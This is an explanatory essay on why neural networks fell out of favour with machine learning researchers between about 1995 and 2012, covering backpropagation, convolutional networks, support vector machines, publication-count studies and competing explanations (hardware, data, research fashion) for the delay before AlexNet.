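# Research fashion and the delayed success of neural networks, 1995 to 2012

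## What happened to neural networks between 1995 and 2012?

Neural networks are computer models that learn a task from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. Nearly all of today's best-known AI systems are neural networks. Their main ideas were in print by the end of the 1980s, and American banks used neural networks to read checks in the 1990s. Yet from the late 1990s most researchers in machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data, preferred other methods. They returned to neural networks in large numbers only after 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won an image recognition contest by a wide margin. AlexNet was far bigger than the networks of the 1990s but not very different in design. Research fashion may have caused much of the delay, or computers may have been too slow and datasets too small.

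### How a network learns to read a digit

*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* describes a program that Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist then at Bell Labs, and his colleagues built to recognize handwritten digits. The program takes in a 16 by 16 pixel image as 256 numbers, each representing a pixel's shade of grey on a scale from −1 to +1. It outputs ten numbers, one per digit. For a picture of a 3, the output for "3" should be +1 and the other nine should be −1.

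A neural network has layers of simple units between its input and output. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a function that keeps the result within bounds. The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are random too. Improving the weights requires *labelled data*, which here means images that a person has marked with the right answer.

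Training then means nudging each weight in whichever direction reduces the error. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998), write the step as

$$W_k = W_{k-1} - \epsilon\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial W}$$

where $W$ stands for the weights, $E$ for the error and $\epsilon$ for the size of the step. The awkward part is the derivative. A weight in an early layer affects the error only through everything that comes after it.

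*Backpropagation* solves this by starting at the output and working backwards. In a toy network with one pixel of value 1, a first weight of 0.5, a second weight of 0.4, and no bounding function, the middle unit has the value 0.5 and the output is 0.2. If the label is 1 and the error is half the squared difference, the error changes with the output at a rate of 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. To get the rate for the second weight, backpropagation multiplies this by the value that flowed into that weight, which gives −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4. For the first weight, it carries the −0.8 back through the second weight and multiplies by the pixel, which gives −0.8 × 0.4 × 1 = −0.32. With a step size of 0.1, the weights move to 0.532 and 0.44, and the output rises from 0.2 to about 0.234. After a few dozen rounds, it is very close to 1. A real network does the same thing with thousands or millions of weights and many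 images.

A *convolutional network* reduces the number of weights needed to process an image by using the same ones at every position. LeCun (1989) proposed scanning the image with a single unit that takes input from only a small patch, and storing its response at each position in a grid called a feature map. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels fits into 144 positions on a 16 by 16 image. Separate units at all those positions would need 3,600 weights in total, whereas one shared unit needs 25 (excluding a constant term). Sharing weights makes sense because a stroke looks much the same in the corner of an image as in the middle.

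### From 1986 to 2012

Accounts of modern neural networks usually start in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, which others had already discovered. *Neurons spike back*, a social history of the field by Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), lists versions from 1970, 1974 and 1985. LeCun and his co-authors trace the basic idea to control theory in the early 1960s, some twenty years before it became popular.

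LeCun spent a year with Hinton in Toronto, moved to Bell Labs in 1988, and by 1989 had a convolutional network reading zip codes for the US Postal Service. In the 1990s, convolutional networks were also used to read checks. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, attempts to extend the networks to larger and more complicated images went badly, and some researchers turned to other work.

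Researchers leaving neural networks could turn to the *support vector machine* (SVM), a method introduced in 1992 and developed into its standard form by 1995. An SVM finds the boundary between two classes that leaves the widest margin to the nearest examples on either side. It is the best-known *kernel method*, meaning that it compares inputs through a fixed similarity function and learns only how to weight the comparisons. This makes its training a *convex optimization* problem, in which every local minimum is also a global one, so unlike neural network training, it is guaranteed not to get stuck in a worse solution.

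The field's main conference, NIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems, now NeurIPS), began in 1987 with a focus on neural networks. *Timeline* (2012), an analysis of the conference's proceedings up to 1999, dates the arrival of kernel methods there to three papers in 1996. Cardon and colleagues describe 1995 to 2007 as lean years for neural networks, with little institutional support and frequent rejections. Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, took an AI course at Princeton in the autumn of 2008 and came away thinking neural networks had become a backwater.

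Meanwhile, a small group around Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio had begun reviving neural networks around 2006 under the name *deep learning*, which refers to networks with many layers. In 2009 Fei-Fei Li's team released ImageNet, a dataset of 14 million labelled images, and from 2010 ran a yearly contest on a subset of it. Entries based on SVMs won in 2010 and 2011. In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered AlexNet, which had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. *From inference to prediction* (2026) treats this result as the demonstration of what convolutional networks could do.

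### The two ends of the gap

The natural ancestor to compare with AlexNet is the digit network in the 1998 paper by LeCun and his co-authors.

| | Digit network, 1998 | AlexNet, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 7 | 8 |
| Trainable weights | 60,000 | 60 million |
| Categories | 10 digits | 1,000 kinds of object |
| Labelled training images | 60,000 | about 1.2 million |

AlexNet had one more layer than LeCun's earlier networks and a thousand times as many weights. A computer vision researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed remembers Li asking LeCun, just after the AlexNet presentation, whether these models differed fundamentally from his models of the 1980s. LeCun reportedly replied, "Nope, they're exactly the same". The interviewee also gives AlexNet 100 million weights, so the details need some caution, and "exactly" is too strong. AlexNet used, for instance, rectified linear units,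 which were simpler and had caught on only shortly before. But Understanding AI also finds few architectural differences between AlexNet and LeCun's earlier networks.

A thousandfold increase in fourteen years is about ten doublings, or one every seventeen months. Computer chips are known for similar growth, which makes a hardware explanation of the gap plausible but doesn't establish it. Nobody was training a network twice as large every seventeen months and reporting that it still fell short, and since the designs were nearly identical, more people working on the design might have succeeded earlier.

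### Counting the papers

The vivid memories of neural network research being rejected come mostly from people whose own work reviewers rejected. Several groups have instead counted papers to measure how far researchers turned away from the field, but their counts differ considerably in what they cover.

The most direct evidence is a count of how often papers mentioned each method. Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, charted the percentage of abstracts in arXiv's artificial intelligence section that mentioned neural networks, support vector machines, Bayesian networks, Markov methods and evolutionary algorithms each year from 1993 to November 2018. All five competed steadily through the 1990s and 2000s, and neural networks pulled ahead after 2012. This suggests a milder shift than a field abandoning one method for another, although Hao notes that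 arXiv held only a fraction of each year's work.

*Topic Space Trajectories* (Schaefermeier, Stumme and Hanika, 2020) is a larger count, covering about 61,000 abstracts from 32 leading machine learning conferences and journals. It used a program to represent each abstract as a mixture of 22 topics, so it measures a topic's share of the text, not the share of papers that use a method. Two of the topics concern neural networks, one about layers and architecture and the other about neurons, spikes and the brain. Both were among the three largest topics in 1987, when the series begins, and both declined after 2000, when SVMs were widely used.

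Part of that fall is an artefact of changes in the data. In 2001 a new machine learning journal started and papers from a large conference on the World Wide Web entered the data in bulk, so any older topic would have shrunk as a proportion. Schaefermeier and colleagues think the trend is visible regardless. Their analysis of NIPS alone, which avoids the problem of changing venues, supports this view. It shows the conference's papers shifting away from both neural network topics, then back towards network architecture around 2010, about two years before AlexNet.

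Two further studies of NIPS used full papers. In a bachelor's thesis, *Trend Analysis in AI Research over Time Using NLP Techniques*, Saari (2019) sorted 8,233 papers into 50 topics and then grouped the years by how similar their topic mixtures were. The years fell into three blocks: 1987 to 1995, 1996 to 2012, and 2013 to 2018. The middle block matches the kernel era almost to the year, which is rather striking because the grouping used only the topic mixtures. But neurology and synapses were among the topics that shrank most after the early years, so some of the apparent retreat from neural networks at NIPS is brain science taking up less of the programme.

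In *Leveraging Language Models for Interpretable Analysis of Narratives in a Large Corpus*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write twenty questions about how a paper treats neural networks and Bayesian methods (methods that reason with explicit probabilities), then had a model answer them for NIPS papers from 1987 to 2019. The neural network view dominated the early years, was out of favour from roughly 1999 to 2013, and rose again from about 2015. Its successor in this analysis was the Bayesian view, which was strongest from 2006 to 2015, but the questions were not designed to detect the SVM. Bai and colleagues chose their subject because the story was already well known, and a language model will have been trained on accounts of it, so their result is weaker independent confirmation than it appears.

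A count that follows a fixed set of old words will also miss much of the return of neural networks. *Clustering and Model Selection via Penalized Likelihood for Different-sized Categorical Data Vectors* (2017) counts NIPS papers and shows neural network architecture declining constantly from 1987 to 2015, even during the boom that followed AlexNet. The likely reason, which the paper gives, is that researchers adopted the new vocabulary of deep learning after 2011. Saari's topics have the same flaw, since one built on "hidden units" falls while another built on "layers" and "architectures" rises.

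Vocabulary cannot explain everything, though. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) reports that the terms "convolutional neural network" and "recurrent neural network" hardly appear before 2012 in NIPS papers from 2000 to 2018. The terms were not new, and LeCun and his co-authors had used "convolutional neural networks" in the abstract of their 1998 paper. Their rarity at NIPS probably means that few people at the conference were working on the kind of network that later succeeded.

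The timing also varied by field. *Exploring Academic Influence of Algorithms by Co-occurrence Network* (2026) examines papers from the ACL, the main conference on language processing. It finds that the SVM first appeared there in 2000, ranked first among algorithms in 2004, and dropped sharply only after 2015. *The Top 10 Topics in Machine Learning Revisited* (2017), which covers about 54,000 abstracts from 2007 to 2016, lists both the SVM and the neural network among the ten leading topics, though that decade includes four years of the boom.

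The decline is hard to find outside the machine learning conferences. For their history, Cardon and colleagues searched Web of Science, an index of journals across the sciences, and collected 106,278 publications with terms such as "artificial neural network" and "perceptron". They compared these with 65,522 publications on symbolic AI, the older approach built on logic and hand-written rules, using terms such as "expert system". Neural networks became clearly dominant in citations in the mid-1990s, when their winter was supposed to be starting. This is compatible with a decline at the machine learning conferences. Neither set of search terms includes SVMs, so the comparison shows neural networks overtaking an approach that was itself in decline, and the index includes work by engineers and natural scientists who never submitted a paper to NIPS.

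Many of those people went on using the method. *Can We 'Feel' the Temperature of Knowledge?* (2020), a study of how scientific topics gain and lose popularity, includes papers from 2004, 2008 and 2012 that use neural networks to estimate solar radiation. The research conferences were turning to kernels in 1998, but according to LeCun and his co-authors, a large proportion of commercial character readers already relied on networks trained with backpropagation.

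Neural networks remained a working tool for engineers, while far fewer machine learning researchers were trying to improve them. The convolutional network dates from 1989, but its major success didn't come until 2012.

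## What explanations have been given for the delay?

Hinton blames slow computers and small datasets for the delay, while LeCun blames the researchers who stopped working on neural networks. Both have a stake in the answer, as do most others who have offered an explanation.

### Slow computers and small datasets

In *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, the slides for a 2012 lecture course, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues begin with the popular explanation that networks with several layers didn't learn well, except for convolutional networks. SVMs, on this account, worked better, needed less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a fancier theory. Hinton's own explanation is that computers were thousands of times too slow, labelled datasets were hundreds of times too small, and deep networks were too small and had badly chosen starting weights.

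The starting weights were typically too small. Backpropagation multiplies the error by each weight it passes back through, so ten layers with weights of 0.4 would leave about a ten-thousandth of the signal, and the early layers would hardly learn. Better starting weights could be found without a faster computer, but only if someone thought the problem was worth working on, so this item on Hinton's list fits an explanation based on scarce attention just as well.

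In his 2015 slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton gave larger figures for 1986, saying that datasets were thousands of times too small and computers millions of times too slow. He added a fourth cause, the wrong choice of function for each unit to apply to its sum, which was again a problem of ideas rather than equipment.

All these factors depend on what the network is meant to do. Computers in the 1990s were fast enough to train a digit reader that banks would pay for. "Thousands of times too slow" presumably means too slow to train something like AlexNet, which leaves open whether a smaller network could have impressed people sooner.

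In 2026 Hinton still held that neural networks had mainly lacked data and computing power after the 1980s, as he told Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning*. He added that nobody could be convinced while computers were slow, because vision researchers dismissed digit reading as not real vision. If that is right, slow hardware also kept researchers away, so the two explanations are not really separate.

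In the same interview, Hinton gives an account that supports lack of attention as an explanation. He says LeCun realized that a neural network could win the ImageNet contest and tried to get students and postdocs in his lab to enter, but they all declined. By then the dataset existed and graphics cards were on sale. However, the contest began only in 2010, so their refusal can explain at most two years of the delay.

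### An old algorithm on a new chip

An experiment also supports the hardware explanation. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained plain networks, without the shared weights of a convolutional network, by ordinary backpropagation. They used MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Before each pass through the data, they slightly rotated, stretched and wobbled the images, so the network rarely trained on the same one twice. The new element was a graphics card (GPU), a chip made for video games, which ran the training about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor.

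The best network built by Cireşan and colleagues had 12 million weights and misread 35 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits. The best earlier published method, which was more complicated, had misread 39. Training took 114.5 hours on the graphics card and would have taken about six months on an ordinary processor of 2010. Cireşan and colleagues estimate that processors were at least 20 times slower when researchers first tried neural networks on MNIST, more than a decade earlier, so the same training would have taken over ten years then.

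A less ambitious result would have been possible on the computers of the late 1990s. Networks of this size got below 1% error in under two hours on the graphics card, and by the same conversion this would have taken roughly two months on a late-1990s machine. A convolutional network, whose design made up for much of the missing computing power, had already reached 0.40% error in 2003, before graphics cards were common in this work.

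The paper concludes only that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of its authors, has since put the point more strongly. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* (2015), he wrote that everybody had to wait for faster computers before very deep learning could be commercially viable. He used "It's the Hardware, Stupid!" as a section title in his *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022).

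Schmidhuber's 2015 critique is mainly a dispute over credit with LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, whose algorithms from 2006 onwards deserve less credit the more the hardware mattered. Schmidhuber also disputes that the field had abandoned convolutional networks until 2012. His group's networks, running on graphics cards, had won a traffic sign contest in 2011 with better results than human readers.

### What would it have cost?

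*How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* (Zach Brown and Alex Fogelson, MIT FutureTech, 2026) gives the broadest version of the hardware explanation. It divides AI progress into four inputs: ideas, data, hardware efficiency and money. It argues that hardware efficiency has been the *binding constraint* for 70 years, meaning the missing input that would have been enough, by itself, to bring success sooner if it had arrived earlier.

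The table shows the price of a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, basic steps of arithmetic), about what a current model such as Anthropic's Claude Opus needs. For the two older machines, the price per operation is the purchase price plus the electricity bill, divided by all the operations the machine could perform in its lifetime and adjusted for inflation. The 2026 figure uses the rental price of a modern chip. The last column applies the same prices to AlexNet, which needed only about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly 200 million times less.

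| Year | Machine | Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP | Cost of AlexNet's training at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | ENIAC, an early US Army computer | $9 billion trillion | $42 trillion |
| 2012 | Titan, a supercomputer | $12 billion | $56 |
| 2026 | Rented Nvidia H100 chips | $105 million | 50 cents |

No one could have trained a model the size of Claude Opus in 1946, and in 2012 only a government or a very large company could have paid for it. Computing prices explain much less of AlexNet's delay. Between 1946 and 2012 the price of an operation fell by a factor of about 1.5 a year on average. Working back at that rate from AlexNet's $56 in 2012 gives about $1,500 in 2004 and $18,000 in 1998, which a well-funded laboratory could have paid.

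This extrapolation is crude. It assumes that prices fell smoothly and that a supercomputer was in constant use, and it counts only one successful run, not the failed ones before it or the work of programming the machine. Still, it gives little reason to think that the price of arithmetic alone delayed AlexNet until 2012.

Brown and Fogelson also compare growth in hardware efficiency with growth in investment. They report a 719 trillion-fold fall in cost from 1946 to 2012, but their own estimates imply 719 billion-fold. They conclude that hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times more than investment over that period. With the corrected figure, it grew only about 1.7 times more, so this comparison no longer singles out hardware.

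Their more interesting claim is that ideas and data are "downstream" of computing power. Faster machines would have produced impressive results earlier, and those results would have shown which methods were promising and drawn in researchers and money. Large collections of text depended on the internet and cheap personal computers. They also cite Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr, who wrote in 1990 that slow computers were keeping neural networks small, so at least some researchers saw the problem at the time.

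Cheap computing made large datasets possible, but people still had to label them. ImageNet existed because Fei-Fei Li's team decided to build it when few others thought a lack of data was the problem. Hardware can also go unused if nobody expects a method to work. Which methods researchers try may in turn depend on what suits the available machines, an effect that the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls the hardware lottery.

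### The demand for theory

LeCun attributes the delay to researchers valuing theory over empirical results. In a 2017 NIPS talk accepting an award for an older paper, the machine learning researcher Ali Rahimi compared current machine learning to alchemy because practice had run so far ahead of theory. LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that this attitude had led the field to abandon neural networks for over ten years, "despite ample empirical evidence that they worked very well in many situations".

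Researchers objected on theoretical grounds that neural network training is not convex, and they moved to methods they could prove things about. LeCun compares them to someone who looks for lost car keys under a street light while knowing that the keys are somewhere else. He thinks engineering usually comes before theory, as when people built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before they had thermodynamics.

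LeCun gave Mitchell much the same account in another episode of *Machine Learning* in 2026. He said that kernel methods and Bayesian networks took over the field and neural networks became "the topic of mockery", although they performed well. He didn't blame anyone in particular, but agreed that much of the process was social.

How far this holds depends on the task. Neural networks worked well for reading characters. There was little evidence in the late 1990s that they worked well on large photographs, and researchers who chose SVMs had practical as well as theoretical reasons.

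LeCun's career shows that the breakup of AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, also contributed to the delay, apart from fashion and hardware. From about 1996 to 2001 he stopped working on neural networks and turned to compressing scanned documents. One reason was that the research community had lost interest. Another was that the breakup left the engineers who built the check readers in one company, the patents on convolutional networks in another, and LeCun in a third.

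LeCun does not deny that hardware mattered. He told Communications of the ACM, a computer science magazine, that his layer-by-layer training worked very well with very fast machines and very large datasets, which researchers had only recently gained access to. In another article in the magazine, he said that experimental results rather than theorems had changed people's minds. Theorists had worried about local minima, which did exist, but bad ones were fairly rare, and larger networks were easier to train. Researchers needed larger networks, and therefore faster computers, to find this out.

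### A bet at Bell Labs

A bet from 1995 records what two well-placed people expected before anyone knew the outcome. Larry Jackel ran a group at Bell Labs. Guyon (2016), who was also a member, recalls in *Data Mining History* that LeCun and Bengio worked there alongside Vladimir Vapnik and Corinna Cortes, two of the people behind the SVM. Guyon describes the group as stimulating and competitive.

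Jackel bet that by 2000 there would be a theory explaining why big neural networks, trained with backpropagation on large datasets, worked so well. Vapnik bet that there wouldn't be, but he would also win if he found the explanation himself. Vapnik also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks.

Hinton showed the document in his 2012 lecture and said that both men had been wrong. Vapnik won the first part, because the theory Jackel expected never arrived, but lost the second, because people went on using the networks he had dismissed. Hinton argued that the size of computers and datasets had held the networks back, rather than the lack of a theory or some hopeless flaw.

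The bet doesn't establish Hinton's diagnosis. It supports LeCun's in one respect, because Jackel believed in neural networks but bet on a theory of them, when he could have bet on how well they would read photographs once computers were a hundred times faster. Two colleagues are a tiny sample, but they worked in the laboratory where both methods were being developed.

Vapnik only partly changed his mind. According to KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015), he acknowledged deep learning's impressive practical results but thought it had the flavour of brute force, which he associated with the devil.

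### Comparing the explanations

Suppose that success needed ideas, hardware, data and attention all at once. Each became available at some date, and success could come only when the last one did:

$$T_{\text{success}} = \max(T_{\text{ideas}},\ T_{\text{hardware}},\ T_{\text{data}},\ T_{\text{attention}})$$

According to Hinton's explanation, hardware and data were the last to arrive, while LeCun's puts attention last, meaning enough researchers willing to put serious work into neural networks. In Brown and Fogelson's explanation, hardware came first and led to the others, so earlier hardware would have made the others arrive earlier too.

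If the ideas were ready in 1989, the hardware in 2004, the data in 2009 and researchers' attention in 2012 (dates chosen purely for illustration), success would come in 2012, when the last of the four arrived. With attention from the start, success would have come three years earlier, in 2009, because the field would still have had to wait for data. Faster computers alone or earlier data alone would not have brought it forward.

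But researchers also make datasets. If a larger neural network community would have built something like ImageNet by 2004, the same extra attention would have brought success that year, eight years early. The size of the gain therefore depends on an assumption about what the additional researchers would have done, which cannot be settled by measuring computer speed.

The delay in this example is 23 years, from 1989 to 2012. One way to estimate what percentage of it was due to fashion is to imagine adding the later hardware, data and research attention to 1989 one at a time, and to credit each with the years it saves when it is added. The percentage then depends on the order in which they are added.

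| Order of the changes | Years credited to attention | Years credited to data | Years credited to hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, data, hardware | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Data, attention, hardware | 8 | 0 | 15 |
| Hardware, data, attention | 23 | 0 | 0 |

Attention accounts for 13% of the delay in the top row, 35% in the middle row and all of it in the bottom row, although all three rows use the same dates. Averaging over all six possible orders attributes 10.5 years, or 46% of the delay, to attention. Averaging is a reasonable way to divide up the delay, but the result doesn't describe anything that could have happened.

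The model is also too rigid, because one input can partly replace another. The convolutional network of 2003 nearly matched a result that a plain network later needed a graphics card to achieve. A date for when hardware was "ready" also means little without specifying the task, the price and the number of failed attempts beforehand. It is more useful to ask how much sooner a result like AlexNet's would have come with a specific change, such as twice as many people working on convolutional networks from 1998.

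## Was the turn to support vector machines reasonable at the time?

For many researchers, taking up convolutional networks in 1998 would have meant giving up support vector machines. These were easier to train than neural networks and more accurate on some tasks.

The SVM began at Bell Labs, where Guyon shared an office with Vapnik. Vapnik was promoting an algorithm he had invented in the 1960s for finding the widest gap between two classes. Guyon's husband, Bernhard Boser, who had been building special hardware for neural networks, programmed the algorithm in the three months before the couple moved to Berkeley. It could draw only straight boundaries, so Guyon suggested adding a trick from another 1960s method. Vapnik resisted at first because the trick came from a competing team at his old institute in Russia, but Boser tried it anyway and it worked.

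### The widest gap

Suppose each example is a list of numbers $x_i$, such as the pixels of an image, with a label $y_i$ of +1 or −1. A linear classifier computes $w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is a list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and the dot product $w \cdot x$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The predicted label is the sign of $w \cdot x + b$.

If one straight boundary separates the two classes, so do infinitely many others, and the SVM picks the one with the widest margin. Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by the same positive number doesn't move the boundary, so we can choose a scale on which the nearest examples score exactly +1 and −1. The margin is then $2/\lVert w \rVert$, where $\lVert w \rVert$ is the length of $w$, so the shortest $w$ gives the widest margin. Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, gives a case with a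 positive example at 1 on the number line and a negative example at 2. The solution is $w = -2$ and $b = 3$, which puts the boundary at 1.5 and gives a margin of 2/2 = 1, the whole distance between the points.

Real data rarely separate cleanly. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, therefore introduced a *soft margin*, which lets each example violate the margin by some amount $\xi_i$ at a price. In its usual form, the SVM minimizes

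$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 - \xi_i,\ \ \xi_i \ge 0$$

The user chooses $C$, and a larger value penalizes violations more heavily. Penalizing the total size of the violations is easier than minimizing the number of errors, because nobody knows a fast method that always finds the boundary with the fewest errors.

An equivalent version, called the *dual* problem, has one unknown $\alpha_i$ for each example instead of one weight for each pixel:

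$$\max_\alpha\ \sum_i \alpha_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j y_i y_j\,(x_i \cdot x_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \alpha_i \le C,\ \ \sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$$

The weights are then $w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$. Many examples typically have $\alpha_i = 0$, and deleting them before training would not change the boundary. The remaining examples are the *support vectors*, which give the method its name.

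### The kernel trick

The dual problem uses the examples only through their dot products. Guyon suggested replacing each dot product with a *kernel*, a function that equals the dot product the examples would have in some larger space. The SVM then finds a flat boundary in that space, which can be curved in the original one, without computing the examples' coordinates in the larger space.

For examples with two numbers each, Burges uses the kernel $K(x, z) = (x \cdot z)^2$, which corresponds to mapping each $x$ to $(x_1^2,\ \sqrt{2}\,x_1x_2,\ x_2^2)$. If $x = (1, 2)$ and $z = (3, 1)$, their dot product is 5, so the kernel is 25. Mapping the two examples explicitly gives $(1, 2\sqrt{2}, 4)$ and $(9, 3\sqrt{2}, 1)$, whose dot product is also 9 + 12 + 4 = 25.

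This kernel can solve a problem that no straight line can. Suppose (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are positive examples, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are negative. After the mapping, the middle number is $\sqrt{2}$ for both positive examples and $-\sqrt{2}$ for both negative ones, so a flat boundary separates them. One solution of the dual sets every $\alpha_i$ to 1/8, with $b = 0$, and the classifier becomes

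$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{8}\left[2(x_1 + x_2)^2 - 2(x_1 - x_2)^2\right] = x_1 x_2$$

which is positive exactly when the two numbers have the same sign.

The kernel saves much more computation on images. With the fourth power instead of the square, the space for a 16 by 16 image has 183,181,376 dimensions, but computing the kernel only requires taking a dot product of 256 terms and raising it to the fourth power. The popular Gaussian kernel, $K(x, z) = e^{-\lVert x - z \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}$, corresponds to a space with infinitely many dimensions.

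### Why training had only one answer

The SVM's objective is convex, or bowl-shaped, and its constraints are linear, so every point on a straight line between two permitted solutions is also permitted. Suppose training stops at solution A when a better solution B exists. A convex function never rises above the straight line joining two points on its graph, so even a small step from A towards B lowers the objective. A is therefore not a local minimum, and the same is true of every solution except the best one.

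Even tiny neural networks lack this property. The toy network with one pixel and two weights has the error $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - w_1w_2)^2$ when the label is 1. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give a perfect output, but halfway between them, at (0, 0), the error is 0.5. Both derivatives are zero there, so a network that starts at (0, 0) never learns. Almost any other starting point avoids this problem in the toy network, but researchers could not be sure of this for large networks.

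SVMs were also easier to set up, which mattered at least as much. A network's designer had to choose the number of layers and units, the step size and the starting weights, and different random starting weights could give different results. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel needed only $C$ and the width $\sigma$. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt wrote in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003) that research on neural networks had slowed because people thought training them took "arcane black magic". But SVMs required judgement too. Burges, who was promoting them, admitted that "the kernel is a very big rug under which to sweep parameters".

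### A guarantee that was too loose

SVMs also had a reputation for resting on solid theory. The best-known result concerns how much worse a classifier can do on new examples than on its training examples. With probability $1 - \eta$,

$$R \le R_{\text{train}} + \sqrt{\frac{h\left(\ln(2l/h) + 1\right) - \ln(\eta/4)}{l}}$$

where $R$ is the true error rate, $R_{\text{train}}$ the error rate on the training examples and $l$ their number. The *VC dimension* $h$ measures how flexible the classifier is. It is the largest number of points, placed as conveniently as possible, that the classifier can split correctly under every possible labelling. For a straight line in a plane it is three.

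With 10,000 training examples, no training errors and a VC dimension of 100, the formula gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 25%. Once the VC dimension passes about 3,700, the limit exceeds 100%, which makes it useless. The SVM with the fourth-power kernel has a VC dimension of more than 183 million, and the VC dimension can be infinite with a Gaussian kernel.

Vapnik answered that a wide margin limits a classifier's flexibility, however many dimensions the space has. Burges proves a version of this for a closely related classifier, but notes that the original argument for SVMs was flawed and that no theory guaranteed their accuracy. In an experiment with 10,000 training digits, the margin-based bound on the error was about 100 times the measured error. The bound could still help in choosing the kernel width $\sigma$, because it and the measured error were lowest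 at nearly the same width.

A simpler bound came much closer to the measured error. If you remove one example and retrain, the boundary can change only if that example was a support vector, so the expected error is at most the expected fraction of examples that are support vectors. For the postal digit classifiers that Cortes and Vapnik trained, this bound was at most 3% per classifier, and the measured error was at most 1.5%. Burges found that this bound, although tighter, did not help in choosing the kernel width.

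Theory gave SVM users a plausible explanation of their results and some guidance, but no useful guarantee of accuracy. The general VC bound also applies to neural networks. The SVM's firm theoretical advantage was that its training problem has a single optimum. This guarantees the best solution to that problem, but not a low error on new data.

### What the digits showed

Support vector machines (SVMs) performed impressively in early experiments. Cortes and Vapnik trained them on 7,300 digits from the US Postal Service and tested them on 2,000 more. People misread 2.5% of these digits. The best ordinary two-layer network misread 6.6%, and LeNet-1, an early convolutional network by LeCun's group, misread 5.1%. SVMs with polynomial kernels of degree two to seven misread between 4.2% and 4.7%, and they trained faster than LeNet-1. Raising the degree from three to seven multiplied the number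 of dimensions in the feature space by about ten billion without raising the error rate, which must have surprised anyone who expected such a flexible classifier to memorize its training data.

Cortes and Vapnik had centred, straightened and smoothed these images first, which helped the SVM. But on a larger set, with 60,000 training digits, their SVM had an error rate of 1.1% without any such preparation, even though they had only two weeks for the test and tried a single kernel. The SVM ignored the layout of the image, so it would have done just as well if the pixels had been scrambled in the same way in every picture. Burges calls such scrambling "an act of vandalism" that would have badly impaired the best neural networks.

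Because SVMs ignored the layout of the pixels, there was also room for improvement. One remedy was the *virtual SVM*. Researchers trained an ordinary SVM, made slightly altered copies of its support vectors, for instance by shifting them a pixel to one side, and trained a second SVM on data that included the copies. Copying only the support vectors kept the second training set small.

Simard and colleagues altered the training images in a more elaborate way, called *elastic distortion*. They gave every pixel a random displacement, blurred the displacements so that neighbouring pixels moved together, and scaled them up. Too little blurring produces noise, and too much merely shifts the whole digit. A moderate amount makes the digit look as if it had been written by a less steady hand.

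Their paper compares these methods on MNIST. Affine distortions are simple changes such as shifting, rotating and stretching. Boosting combines several networks, with the later ones trained with more emphasis on the earlier ones' mistakes.

| Method | Distortions in training | Error |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | Affine | 1.4% |
| LeNet-5, the digit network of 1998 | Affine | 0.8% |
| Boosted LeNet-4 | Affine | 0.7% |
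| Virtual SVM | Affine | 0.6% |
| Ordinary two-layer network | None | 1.6% |
| Ordinary two-layer network | Affine | 1.1% |
| Ordinary two-layer network | Elastic | 0.7% |
| Simple convolutional network | Affine | 0.6% |
| Simple convolutional network | Elastic | 0.4% |

Among the earlier results that Simard and colleagues used for comparison, the virtual SVM had the lowest error. Their own convolutional network only matched the SVM when trained with affine distortions, but made about 20 fewer errors per 10,000 digits when trained with elastic ones. A researcher looking at the field just before 2003 could reasonably have concluded that kernel methods had caught up with convolutional networks on the networks' best-known task.

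*Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (Bengio and LeCun, 2007) gives slightly different figures. It lists the 1.4% SVM as trained on undistorted images and a virtual SVM at 0.8%. If the 1.4% SVM was trained on undistorted images, it slightly outperformed an ordinary network trained on the same images, which had 1.6% error. The paper also lists an SVM with elastic distortions at 0.67%, about the same as the ordinary network's 0.7% but well above the convolutional network's 0.4%.

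The convolutional network of 2003 also weakened the complaint about black magic. It had two convolutional layers followed by two ordinary ones, and left out most of the refinements that specialists had recommended. Simard and colleagues suspected that some of those refinements had been needed only because computers were slow. Their own computers were about 30 times faster than those of eight years earlier, so they could make hundreds of passes through the data. John Platt, one of the three, had also developed a fast way of training SVMs, so the result did not come only from partisans of neural networks.

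### Beyond images

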